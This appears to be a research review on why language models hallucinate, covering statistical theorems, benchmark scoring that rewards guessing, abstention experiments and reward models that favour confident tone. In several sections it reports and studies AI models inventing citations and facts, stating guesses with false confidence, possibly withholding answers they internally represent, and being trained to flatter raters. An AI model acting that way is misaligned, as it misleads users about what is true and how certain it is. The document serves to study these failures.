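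*Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge* argues that a language model that produces the most probable text will deny a fact it "knows" whenever the denial is more probable. In an extreme case, it would say in Danish that it doesn't speak Danish, if that were the most probable reply.

Fabrication is easier to detect than camera tampering, because anyone can look up a court case or a birthday. But to reward "I don't know" only when it is honest, a developer must find out whether the model has the answer. The developer can't observe that directly, just as the weather model's developers can't observe the sunshine.

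### The lawyer who always knows the precedent

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write in *Don’t hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?* (2025) that hallucinations reveal "both a limitation and a misalignment". The piece is part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Their example is a legal brief about excessive force in arrests for minor offenses. A human lawyer would cite real cases, such as *Jones v. Parmley*. A model that doesn't know the case law might write a similar paragraph around an invented case, *Carson v. Haddonfield*, with a volume, a page number and a summary of the ruling. Lawyers don't write in briefs that they are unfamiliar with the relevant law, so the invented citation is closer to what a lawyer would write than an admission of ignorance would be, and training reinforces it. The model is limited because it lacks the precedents, but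 it is also misaligned because it produces an imitation of a brief when the user wanted one that would hold up in court.

Yudkowsky and Soares think telling the model to say "I don't know" may not help. The model may then play a lawyer who would admit ignorance but happens to know the precedents, and so never has to admit it. This would explain why a model told to give Adam Kalai's birthday only "if you know" still gave three wrong dates. *Instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift* makes a similar point about models trained to answer as ideal experts. An ideal expert is never confused, so imitating one doesn't require a model to notice its own confusion.

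Leo Gao's *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021) gives the mathematics behind this. Let h be something that the writer of a text knew and the model doesn't, such as which case is the right precedent. A model that imitates the writer perfectly, given what it knows, assigns a text x the probability

P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) P(h)

where P(h) is how likely the model takes each possible h to be. Sampling from this sum is equivalent to picking one h at random, in proportion to P(h), and then writing as if one had observed it. For example, suppose the model considers 100 cases equally likely to be the precedent. It will cite each of them 1% of the time, and it will never write "I don't know", because the writers it imitates knew the answer. Each brief will cite one case with complete assurance, and 99% of the briefs will be wrong. The model's uncertainty is real, but it appears only in the spread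 of probability across possible briefs, and a reader sees just one of them.

Gao points out that imitation can also have the reverse effect, leading a model that knows more than the writer to perform as if it knew less. The same kind of training could therefore produce both invented precedents and the mediocre medical advice that interested Cotra.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe the model as trying to sound like a confident lawyer, but in a footnote they decline to say what motivates it. It might have a literal drive to imitate people, sixteen drives that together look like imitation, or machinery that isn't best described as motivation. They claim only that training on text prediction reinforced invented citations more than admissions of ignorance, and that this somehow left the model with a tendency its developers did not intend, which is all the argument needs. Chen and colleagues also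 doubted that "intent" applies to a model like Codex, and they based their test on capacities instead.

The footnote ends with a more important concession, that modern models also receive other kinds of training, which could in theory fix hallucination. Yudkowsky and Soares say that, in practice, training for user satisfaction has taught models to flatter users while continuing to hallucinate. They may be right, but then text prediction can't fully explain what a finished chatbot does.

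### A guess on an exam

In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (March 2026), Scott Alexander compares hallucination to guessing on a test. At school he filled in "C" on multiple-choice questions he couldn't answer. Asked who negotiated the purchase of southern Arizona from Mexico, he could also have written "John Smith", the name of about one American in 10,000, for a tiny chance of a point. Students rarely do this because they would look foolish. Embarrassment doesn't deter a model, and over trillions of tokens even wild guesses are sometimes rewarded. Alexander concludes that models start out hallucinating all the time and that companies then reduce the rate in post-training. He calls this "a story about alignment" because models have learned to produce what scores well in training, while people want useful advice.

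Alexander writes that training doesn't punish wrong guesses, which isn't quite right for pretraining. Any probability a model puts on the wrong token is unavailable for the right one, which lowers its score. In a talk on *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai says that pretraining encourages hallucination even though it leaves models calibrated, and that post-training then penalizes "I don't know" as heavily as an error. An exam that gives a blank and a wrong answer the same zero is therefore a better analogy for post-training than for pretraining, where Alexander applies it.

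His original title was "Lies, Not Hallucinations". He still likes that framing because researchers have reported that features related to deception are active while a model hallucinates, and he infers from this that the model knows what it is doing. Friends talked him out of the title. The model has no better answer than "John Smith", so it gives its real best guess, though it knows the guess is very unlikely to be right.

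### Withheld answers and knowing guesses

People who call hallucination an alignment failure often conflate two claims. The first is that the model has the true answer but gives a different one (the overridden answer). The second is that the model has no answer but has some sign that it is guessing (the ignored signal). Cotra and the work on latent knowledge address the first claim, while Alexander's essay addresses the second.

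Better training would have different benefits under the two claims. If models represent correct answers but withhold them, it could give users true statements they don't get today. If models represent only that they are guessing, it can replace falsehoods with admissions of ignorance, but it can't supply the name of the man who bought southern Arizona. Withholding is also closer to dishonesty, since a guessing model that answers "John Smith" doesn't contradict anything it represents. But its confident tone still misrepresents how likely the answer is to be right, so Alexander's first title was not entirely wrong.

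Yudkowsky and Soares commit to neither claim. In their example the model doesn't know the precedents, so it has nothing to withhold. They leave open whether it knows that it is guessing, writing that models "either can't always notice or don't always care". If a model can't notice, its invented precedent is an unmarked gap, which Chen and colleagues' test would not count as misalignment. Yudkowsky and Soares can still call it misalignment because they use the word for any mismatch between the behavior training produces and the behavior users want. Some of their disagreement with skeptics like Marcus is therefore about what to call the failure, since both sides can agree that the model had no idea it was inventing a case.

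### Whether there is anything to elicit

Both claims depend on the model's internal states. To withhold an answer, a model needs a truth signal, meaning an internal state that separates true statements from false ones. It can guess knowingly with only an ignorance signal, a state that marks when it doesn't know the answer.

A commenter replying to Cotra questioned whether GPT-3 had a truth signal at all. GPT-3 might have an accurate picture of medicine and add the mistakes of whatever kind of person it is imitating. Or it might have only a mass of things people are likely to write about medicine, with nothing to mark which are correct. In that case there would be no separate medical knowledge to elicit, and developers would have to supply the standard of truth from outside, for instance by hiring doctors to grade the answers. The commenter expected GPT-3 to fall somewhere between these extremes.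 The discussion also raised the possibility that researchers could mine GPT-3's output for patterns in what patients report, as they might with a survey. They could learn some medicine that way, but it wouldn't show that the model had medical knowledge that its answers had left out.

If truths and errors are thoroughly mixed, the claim about withheld answers fails. By Chen and colleagues' standard, knowledge that doctors had to add would not show a latent capacity. The objection is weaker against Alexander's claim. A model that can't tell good medical advice from bad could still distinguish aspirin, which its training data covers at length, from an acronym that the data never mentions. That would be enough for it to abstain on the acronym, but it would not help with broken mirrors or Harry Shearer, since the training data covers both extensively.

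*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* shows what a separate truth signal would look like. The researchers fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes, especially on the middle layers, usually recovered the correct answer even when the model gave a wrong one. But these models also learned to answer correctly when Bob was absent, so there was good reason to expect that they represented the correct answer. There is no such reason in the case of an ordinary hallucination. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) concludes more broadly from earlier probe studies that models often have relevant knowledge before they reliably express it.

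Three tests could help distinguish a separate truth signal from a mixture. Researchers could train a probe on true and false statements about one subject and test it on another, including popular misconceptions. A probe that detects truth should still work, but one that has only learned to detect what people commonly say will do well on capital cities and fail on the superstition that breaking a mirror brings bad luck. Researchers could also fine-tune a model on a small set of correct answers and then ask it about unrelated facts. If it improves on those as well, it probably had the knowledge already, and if it improves only on the facts in the training set, the fine-tuning supplied it. A third test is to alter the signal and see whether the answers change, as the Othello researchers did with their model's representation of the board.

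The relevant evidence for knowing guesses is an ignorance signal that separates the questions a model will get right from those on which it will fabricate. Finding one would not prove Alexander's stronger claim that the model knows what it is doing. Neuroscientists have recorded different brain activity for true and false memories that people endorse equally, so even in a person an internal difference doesn't necessarily mean awareness. Fabrication would still count as a control failure without awareness, as long as the signal was reliable enough for a developer to train the model to act on it.

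## Why learning to predict text produces fabrication even from true data

Gao's formula describes a model that imitates writers who know more than it does. Kalai and colleagues prove a more general result that covers text predictors of any architecture. Their article, published in *Nature* in April 2026, revises the preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

The proof has to account for language models that never make an error, such as one that replies "I don't know" to everything or one that recites random documents from an error-free training text. Both are bad text predictors. Pretraining rewards a model for giving each text, including texts it has not seen, roughly the probability that text has in the source of the training data. Kalai and colleagues show that we should expect a model that does this well to generate certain kinds of error.

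### From generating text to classifying it

Imagine a quiz in which each item is a statement to be marked valid or invalid. Half of the items come from the same source as the training text, which Kalai and colleagues assume to be free of errors. The other half are plausible errors picked at random. A language model can take this quiz without further training, because it already assigns a probability to every text. We mark a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and invalid otherwise. Theorem 1 connects the quiz result to the errors the model makes when it writes:

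err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, err_iiv is the share of the quiz it gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and |V| is the number of valid texts, which include admissions of ignorance. If the last two terms are small, the model generates errors at least about twice as often as it misclassifies statements.

The factor of two arises because the quiz is half true and half false. If the model wrongly passes a false statement, it must have given that statement a probability above 1/|E|. The statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the quiz, so the model writes it more than twice as often as the quiz contains it. Now suppose the model wrongly rejects some true statements that together make up 10% of the training source, and therefore 5% of the quiz. If the model is calibrated, texts below the threshold must also make up about 10% of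 its output. True statements can account for very little of that 10%, because there are few of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be errors.

The term |V|/|E| is the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. For a birthday it is tiny, since there is one right date and 364 wrong ones. The term δ measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training source that does. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with too much or too little probability above the threshold could predict better by rescaling those probabilities. But a small δ doesn't require knowledge, since a model that gave every text the same probability would have a δ of zero.

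Suppose a person's birthday never appeared in a model's training data, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 days. Each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects all of them, including the true one. It is therefore wrong only on the true half of the quiz, which makes err_iiv one half. Since only one date is valid, the theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

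The model could avoid all these errors by replying "I don't know", but it would then predict the training text badly. If texts about this person always state a date, that reply never occurs in the training source, so δ rises to 1, and the bound drops below zero and no longer requires any errors. Adding admissions of ignorance to the training text helps only partly, because a calibrated model learns to abstain about as often as the text does, rather than whenever it lacks the answer.

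### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023) had already shown, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, how many errors to expect in practice for what they call arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict. One of their examples is a post about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard makes a good prediction when it suggests "sandwich" after "tuna", but if the same predictor writes such posts by itself, nearly all of them will be false.

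The error rate depends on how many facts are missing from the training text, which a method devised by Alan Turing can estimate from the text itself. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are each the only one of their species. Turing's method estimates that the next butterfly has about a 20% chance of belonging to a species the naturalist hasn't caught yet. Statisticians call this probability the missing mass.

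Kalai and colleagues apply the estimate to questions and answers. Their singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. Theorem 3 states that, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The term with N allows for chance in which facts the training text happened to include.

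Suppose the training data contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday, giving a singleton rate of 20%. The second term subtracts 0.5 percentage points and the third subtracts 1.5, so a perfectly calibrated model should fabricate on at least 18% of birthday questions, or "about 20%". With only a million statements and the same singleton rate, the third term grows to 11.8 points and the guaranteed rate falls below 8%. National capitals appear many times in the training text, so their singleton rate is near zero and the theorem implies no minimum error rate, which is consistent with how rarely models get capitals wrong.

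Facts that appear once in the training data help estimate how often people will ask about facts it never mentions, assuming questions come from the same distribution as the data. The model may have memorized every fact that appears once, so these are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong. Training gives the model no information about the unmentioned facts, and the proof treats the missing birthdays as if someone drew them at random after training.

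More text of the same kind may not solve the problem. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many natural collections, a constant fraction of items appears exactly once, however large the collection grows. For example, new obituaries and town meeting minutes continually add facts that nobody repeats.

### Letter counts and invented references

Models sometimes fabricate answers they could have learned from their training data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports that DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta AI did no better, with some answers as high as 6 and 7. Counting letters follows a simple rule, so missing facts can't explain these errors. The model reads the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which makes its letters harder to count. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out letter by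 letter and correctly counted one D.

Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to a poor model, meaning either a design that can't represent the pattern well or a design that could but has been badly fitted to the data. They illustrate the case of a bad design with the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two before it. Such a model can't tell whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the "she" or "he" is too far back. For questions with C possible answers, one of them correct, they prove that

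err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt(G)

where opt(G) is the lowest error rate that any model of that design could reach on the validity quiz. For the trigram model C is 2 and opt(G) is one half, so it gets at least half of these sentences wrong, however much text it trains on.

Invented references seem to belong here too. Authors list their publications on web pages and CVs, and other people cite them, so few titles should appear only once and the singleton rate for references is probably low. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that poor representation could be the cause and concede that a neural network "is less reliable than a database of publication titles", even when the database contains only titles from the training data. Kalai and Vempala had earlier suggested limited capacity as a cause, since the same parameters must store many other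 kinds of information. They thought this justified letting a model use a database of facts when it writes.

This is close to Marcus's point about databases. In the theory of Kalai and colleagues, then, a capability deficit explains much of why models fabricate references. But a network that stores titles unreliably could still decline to give one, and the theorem about poor models covers only questions that the model must answer.

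It can be hard to tell why a model fabricated an answer. When asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama gave three different wrong titles, with dates from 2002 to 2007, though Kalai finished it at Carnegie Mellon in 2001. The title may have been missing from the training text, or it may have appeared there several times and the models failed to store it.

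### What the theorem leaves open

Kalai and colleagues construct a simple program that almost reaches the singleton bound, which shows that the bound can't be improved much. The program memorizes every answer in the training data and repeats it when asked. If it has never seen an answer to a question, it abstains as often as the training text does on that question, and otherwise picks an answer at random. It is perfectly calibrated, and its error rate is approximately the singleton rate.

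This program has a perfect ignorance signal, because it uses one rule for questions it has seen answered and guesses at random on the others. If its developer replaced the random guess with "I don't know", it would make no more errors. Its fabrications are therefore examples of an ignored signal.

But the theorem applies whether or not a network can tell a familiar name from an unfamiliar one. Its bound concerns only what a model writes, so it can't show whether a fabricating model has any internal sign that it doesn't know the answer. The theorem explains why a model lacks some answers and why a base model makes them up, but not why an assistant still does so after post-training.

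Post-training can break the link between prediction and error because, unlike pretraining, it doesn't reward calibration. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities matched its accuracy well, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning. (These tests measured a different kind of calibration from δ.) The preprint states that hallucinations "are inevitable only for base models". As evidence, it describes a program that uses a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and abstains on everything else. A skeptic could fairly reply that this program is the kind of system Marcus recommends and doesn't show that a neural network can be as reliable.

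In *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues present hallucination as a product of training objectives and evaluation incentives "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency". This claim goes further than their theorems, since they themselves attribute errors in letter counting and references to poor models. Three of the four authors work or have worked for OpenAI, which has an interest in the more hopeful reading, but that doesn't affect the proofs.

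A model that gives up calibration doesn't automatically stop fabricating. A model that was certain of one randomly chosen birthday would be badly calibrated and still almost always wrong. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, make this precise for the earlier framework of Kalai and Vempala. They call the probability that a model produces statements absent from its training data its innovation rate, g(U). If K is the largest possible number of true statements and |U| is the number of statements the model hasn't seen, then with a probability of at least 1 − K/|U|

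hallucination rate ≥ g(U)/(K + 1)

Nearly all new statements are false, so a model that spreads its probability over many of them will mostly produce false ones, and a model that concentrates on one will probably have picked a false one. Das and Srivastava conclude that a model in this framework can avoid hallucination only by never saying anything new. The guaranteed minimum amount of hallucination is tiny when K is large, but they also prove a less certain bound under which nearly all of the new output is false.

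Das and Srivastava point out that both bounds rest on a strong assumption, because the framework ignores what statements mean. It counts a statement as a fact if the source of the training text could have produced it, and it treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but wrong for arithmetic, where a model can learn a rule and correctly answer a sum it has never seen. Kalai and Vempala likewise found no statistical reason for models to hallucinate on such systematic facts. Das and Srivastava add that feedback on a model's outputs may reduce hallucination even if the model continues to produce new statements.

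### Tests of the singleton rate

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction on models small enough to control completely. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 lists, each giving a film's actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, and then used it to generate 10,000 more. As they raised the singleton rate from 0% to 100% by changing how often facts repeated, the share of generated lists that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%.

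The direction of the relationship matches the theory, but the singleton rate predicted the actual error rate poorly. A model trained entirely on singletons was wrong only half the time. The theorem allows this because miscalibration, which the bound subtracts, rose with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns also found that the strength of the relationship varied widely with the type and size of model, so they tested only its general shape.

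They then fine-tuned four small language models, two T5 models and two GPT-2 models, on invented biographies. As before, the models made fewer false statements when the biographies were repeated more often. They also deliberately made the models miscalibrated by repeating some of the training examples. In the smallest T5 model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucination by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, though it would have kept improving without the change. In the GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of modern chatbots, repetition reduced hallucination by 8–10% when it came early in training but increased it when it came late.

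This supports the claim that calibration and hallucination trade off, but the remedy has little to do with admitting ignorance. Miao and Kearns think repetition works by making a model favor facts it has learned with high confidence when it writes freely. But a model can't answer a question about an obscure person with a fact about someone else. The journal's reviewers for the study were "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", evidently Kalai and Vempala, who have a stake in the theory.

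Das and Srivastava tested simple models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of generated reviews that were new closely tracked the share that human and AI judges rejected. But the judges only decided whether a text could be a review, so the test measured plausibility more than truth.

### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes the bolder claim that no training method can eliminate hallucination from any language model. The paper treats a model as a computable function from prompts to outputs, and the truth as another function, f, with exactly one correct output for each prompt. It counts a model as hallucinating if its output differs from f's on even one prompt.

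The proof uses Georg Cantor's diagonalization technique. It lists all the models of some class in the rows of a table and all possible prompts in the columns. It then defines f to differ from the first model's output on the first prompt, from the second model's output on the second prompt, and so on, so every model is wrong on at least one prompt. If f instead differs on the nth prompt from the outputs of all the first n models, every model is wrong on infinitely many prompts.

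The conclusion depends on choosing the truth to contradict the models, and real facts such as Kalai's birthday aren't chosen that way. The proof also counts any output that differs from f's as a hallucination. A program that always replies "I don't know" is a computable function, so it hallucinates by this definition even though it never states a falsehood. Xu and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also accept that their main theorem doesn't apply to models that get information from outside sources such as databases.

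Their more practical examples involve problems that take too long to compute. For instance, the number of strings of n letters from a two-letter alphabet doubles with each added letter, so a model with limited time can't list them all once n is large. It could still respond that the list is too long.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) extends the claim to problems no algorithm can solve, such as deciding for every computer program whether it will eventually stop. The paper proves that any model gets infinitely many of these cases wrong, but the proof assumes the model always answers yes or no. It also argues that a finite model can't store unlimited facts, but a model that lacks a fact doesn't have to invent one.

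A model can also be wrong on infinitely many prompts and still be wrong very rarely. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove that a suitable algorithm with enough good training data can make the probability of hallucination arbitrarily small, even where the diagonal argument holds. The failures can all fall on prompts that almost nobody will enter. Panigrahi and Wei (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, study a related setting in which a program makes errors forever but at a limited rate, which can approach zero over time.

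Suzuki and colleagues conclude that when hallucination is a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not a law of computation. Their theorem assumes no pattern connecting one question to another, so "enough" data would have to cover nearly everything users are likely to ask. For facts like birthdays, that means reducing Turing's missing mass to nearly zero.

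## How grading rewards a guess over an admission of ignorance

Post-training gives developers a chance to stop a model from inventing birthdays. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models works against this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know."

### Why a guess beats a blank

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model that has no idea when someone's birthday is has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point if it guesses a date, and no chance if it abstains. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is the best strategy on every question graded this way, whatever the model believes about the answer. At least one possible answer has a chance above zero of being correct, so the best guess scores higher on average than abstaining.

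Some school exams discourage guessing by deducting marks for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × L

which is above zero only if

p > L/(1 + L)

If L, the penalty for a wrong answer, is 0, a model should guess whenever it has any chance of being right. The confidence threshold for answering is 50% when L is 1, 75% when L is 3 and 90% when L is 9. A model that is 60% sure should answer if L is 1, because it would gain 0.2 points on average, but not if L is 3, because it would lose 0.6. Awarding points for abstention works equally well. If errors carry no penalty but "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, the threshold is again 75%.

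### What popular benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks featured on four popular leaderboards in June 2025, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, and SWE-bench, a set of software problems. Nine give no credit for admitting ignorance. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its grading instructions still seem to favor guessing, since a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply that contains hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

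Humanity's Last Exam also reports how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, but this doesn't measure hallucination. A model that invented every answer and gave each one 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated. The survey is more than a year old, and practice has changed somewhat since. Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" that subtracts a point for each error, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more than 50% likely to be right.

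A benchmark can allow abstention and still reward guesses. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and graded each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The intent was for models to skip questions they weren't confident about. But according to Kalai and colleagues, people often use accuracy alone as the headline result.

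By that measure, OpenAI's o4-mini scores higher than the newer GPT-5-mini, with 20.6% of answers correct against 16.0%. But o4-mini answered 76.8% of the questions wrongly and GPT-5-mini only 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini abstained on most questions. The table shows each model's score per 100 questions under four penalties, calculated from these percentages. A model that always abstained would score zero in every row.

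| Cost of an error (L) | Answer only above | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20.6 | 16.0 |
| 1 | 50% | −56.2 | −4.8 |
| 3 | 75% | −209.8 | −46.4 |
| 9 | 90% | −670.6 | −171.2 |

A penalty of about a twelfth of a point per error would be enough to put GPT-5-mini ahead.

Kalai and colleagues then told both models that errors carried no penalty and that they should never abstain. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's, and its error rate rose to 76.7%. It answered about 62 more questions per hundred and got about 6 of those right, or roughly 9%. It had been right on 43% of the questions it originally chose to answer. GPT-5-mini had therefore been abstaining mostly where it would have been wrong, which is good evidence that it has an ignorance signal and partly acts on it.

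The survey shows what benchmarks reward, but not how much fabrication they cause. OpenAI's summary, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, accepts that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Evaluations affect hallucination through developers, who choose data, algorithms and models with the scores in mind. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini, so developers can't care only about accuracy.

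Training can reward guessing more directly, because the automatic reward in post-training is often the same right-or-wrong mark and so reinforces every lucky guess. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) treats this standard reward as the case where the penalty for wrong answers is zero, and proposes subtracting points for them during training as well.

### An experiment with hidden and stated rules

Kalai and colleagues tested whether scoring encourages developers to use a method that reduces fabrication. They used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four models: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The method was a consistency check in which the model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains.

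They ran the models with and without this check under two kinds of test. In a closed-rubric test, the usual kind, the prompt contains only the question. In an open-rubric test, it also states how the grader will score errors and abstentions. With a threshold of 75%, for example, the prompt tells the model to abstain if its chance of being correct is below that, and adds that an abstention counts as 75% correct. The table gives the average score per question, first without the check and then with it.

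| Model | Hidden rule, L = 0 | Hidden rule, L = 1 | Stated rule, L = 0 | Stated rule, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With the rule hidden, the check lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%. The score at L = 1 is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so the table implies that the check also cut GPT-5's errors from 44% of questions to 14%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check, even though it removed about two-thirds of the errors.

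When the prompt stated that errors carried no penalty, the check no longer lowered any model's score. This result is less impressive because the check had also changed. A model under this rule must never abstain, so Kalai and colleagues had it choose the better of its two answers when they disagreed. At L = 1 the check was the same whether or not the prompt stated the penalty, and it raised every model's score in both cases. The penalty is therefore enough to make the check worthwhile. Stating the penalty also helps separately, because the model can adjust to it. Without the check, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the prompt didn't state the penalty and 0.18 when it did.

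In the same experiment, about four in five of the answers that the check removed from GPT-5's output were wrong, compared with just under half of all its answers before the check. Disagreement between two attempts is therefore a usable signal of ignorance, and a single answer often doesn't reflect it. This fits the case of the ignored signal. But the check can't catch a false answer that the model gives twice, which may explain most of the remaining 14%.

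### Why models still answer when errors are costly

With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the prompt stated the rule. They would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. A negative score means that a model's accuracy on the questions it answered was below the threshold, which was 75% for the 3-point penalty and 90% for the 9-point penalty.

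Incentives alone don't easily explain this, because the models were given the rule and it favored abstention. In all but one case they abstained more as the penalty rose, but still not enough. Either they overestimate their chance of being right, or they estimate it reasonably well but don't act on the estimate. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out about a similar rule that a threshold gives a model an incentive but doesn't ensure that it can estimate its chance of success accurately.

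Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found evidence of both faults. They set penalties for wrong answers from 0.1 to 100 points and asked models how confident they were. When the penalty is at least 10 points, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure. At those penalties on Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-nano's average stated confidence was 51%, but its decisions matched the rule only 19% of the time. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. When the researchers applied the rule to GPT-5-nano's stated confidence themselves, its score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.69 to almost zero.

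Gemini 3 Flash's main problem was that it estimated its own accuracy poorly. It was 89% confident on average, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 50 percentage points. It still scored −0.17 when the researchers applied the rule for it. No model in this comparison scored above zero even with that help, so much of the improvement may have come from answering fewer questions. Wang and colleagues also caution that stated confidence may not match a model's internal estimate.

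There is good evidence that models can use their confidence when deciding whether to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, converted 1,000 SimpleQA questions to multiple choice with four options. They measured each model's confidence when it had to answer, then added a fifth option, to abstain. Low confidence predicted abstention far better than other features of the question, and altering the confidence signal inside one model changed how often it abstained.

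However, the prompt strongly encouraged abstention. In it, the researchers told the models that it was "better to be safe than sorry" and warned that some questions might have no correct option, though all of them did. They also excluded a Llama model from the analysis because it abstained only 4% of the time. In a later phase, they told models how confident to be before answering. Moon (2026) reports in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. Since a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, a model following that instruction should almost never abstain. GPT-4o seems to have used its confidence to choose which questions to skip without applying the threshold it was given.

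Moon tried to separate the two faults by testing 12 versions of four small open models with the wording of Kalai and colleagues' prompt. With the threshold at 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, however, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. A test that reported only the high abstention rate would have made these models look cautious, even though they were responding to the prompt's wording rather than the threshold.

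In another test, Moon removed the need for self-assessment. The prompt showed a model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly), the small models averaged 0.037, though some of them partly relied on their own estimates instead of the one in the prompt. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but raising the threshold still barely changed how often they abstained on their own answers.

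The models' own probability estimates were informative but miscalibrated. Moon asked each model whether its answer was true, and a program withheld the answer if the probability of "yes" was below 75%. This did worse than always abstaining. After Moon recalibrated the estimates using answers already marked right or wrong, the program used a 50% threshold, answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right. But when Moon recalibrated on one set of trivia questions and tested on a harder set, the program did worse than the models had done with the "I abstain" line.

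The small models show both faults. Failing to apply a threshold is closer to a control failure, because an outside program can apply one using the estimates the model already provides. The need to correct those estimates for each new subject is closer to a deficit in self-assessment. The balance is less clear for frontier models, which respond more to stated penalties than the small ones do and weren't included in Moon's tests. The incentive account could also explain part of the failure, because training mostly under right-or-wrong marks does little to reward a model for weighing its confidence against a penalty.

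### How human ratings favor a confident tone

To train an assistant on human ratings, developers have people compare pairs of replies, then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which reply people would choose. They then train the assistant to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. If raters prefer confident replies, the assistant can learn to sound sure whether or not it is right.

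*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters mark down replies that admit uncertainty, and often prefer a confident answer that is slightly wrong to a hedged one that is accurate. The paper adds no new data.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) provides stronger evidence by testing reward models directly. The researchers compared the scores of right and wrong answers with and without an added expression of uncertainty. A good reward model should score a wrong answer higher when it admits doubt than when it is stated flatly, but every model they tested significantly preferred the flat version. Adding doubt to the correct answer also cut the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Some preference for directness is reasonable when the answer is correct, since hedging makes it less useful. The researchers reduced the bias in every model by adjusting its internals, so reward models don't have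 to be this biased.

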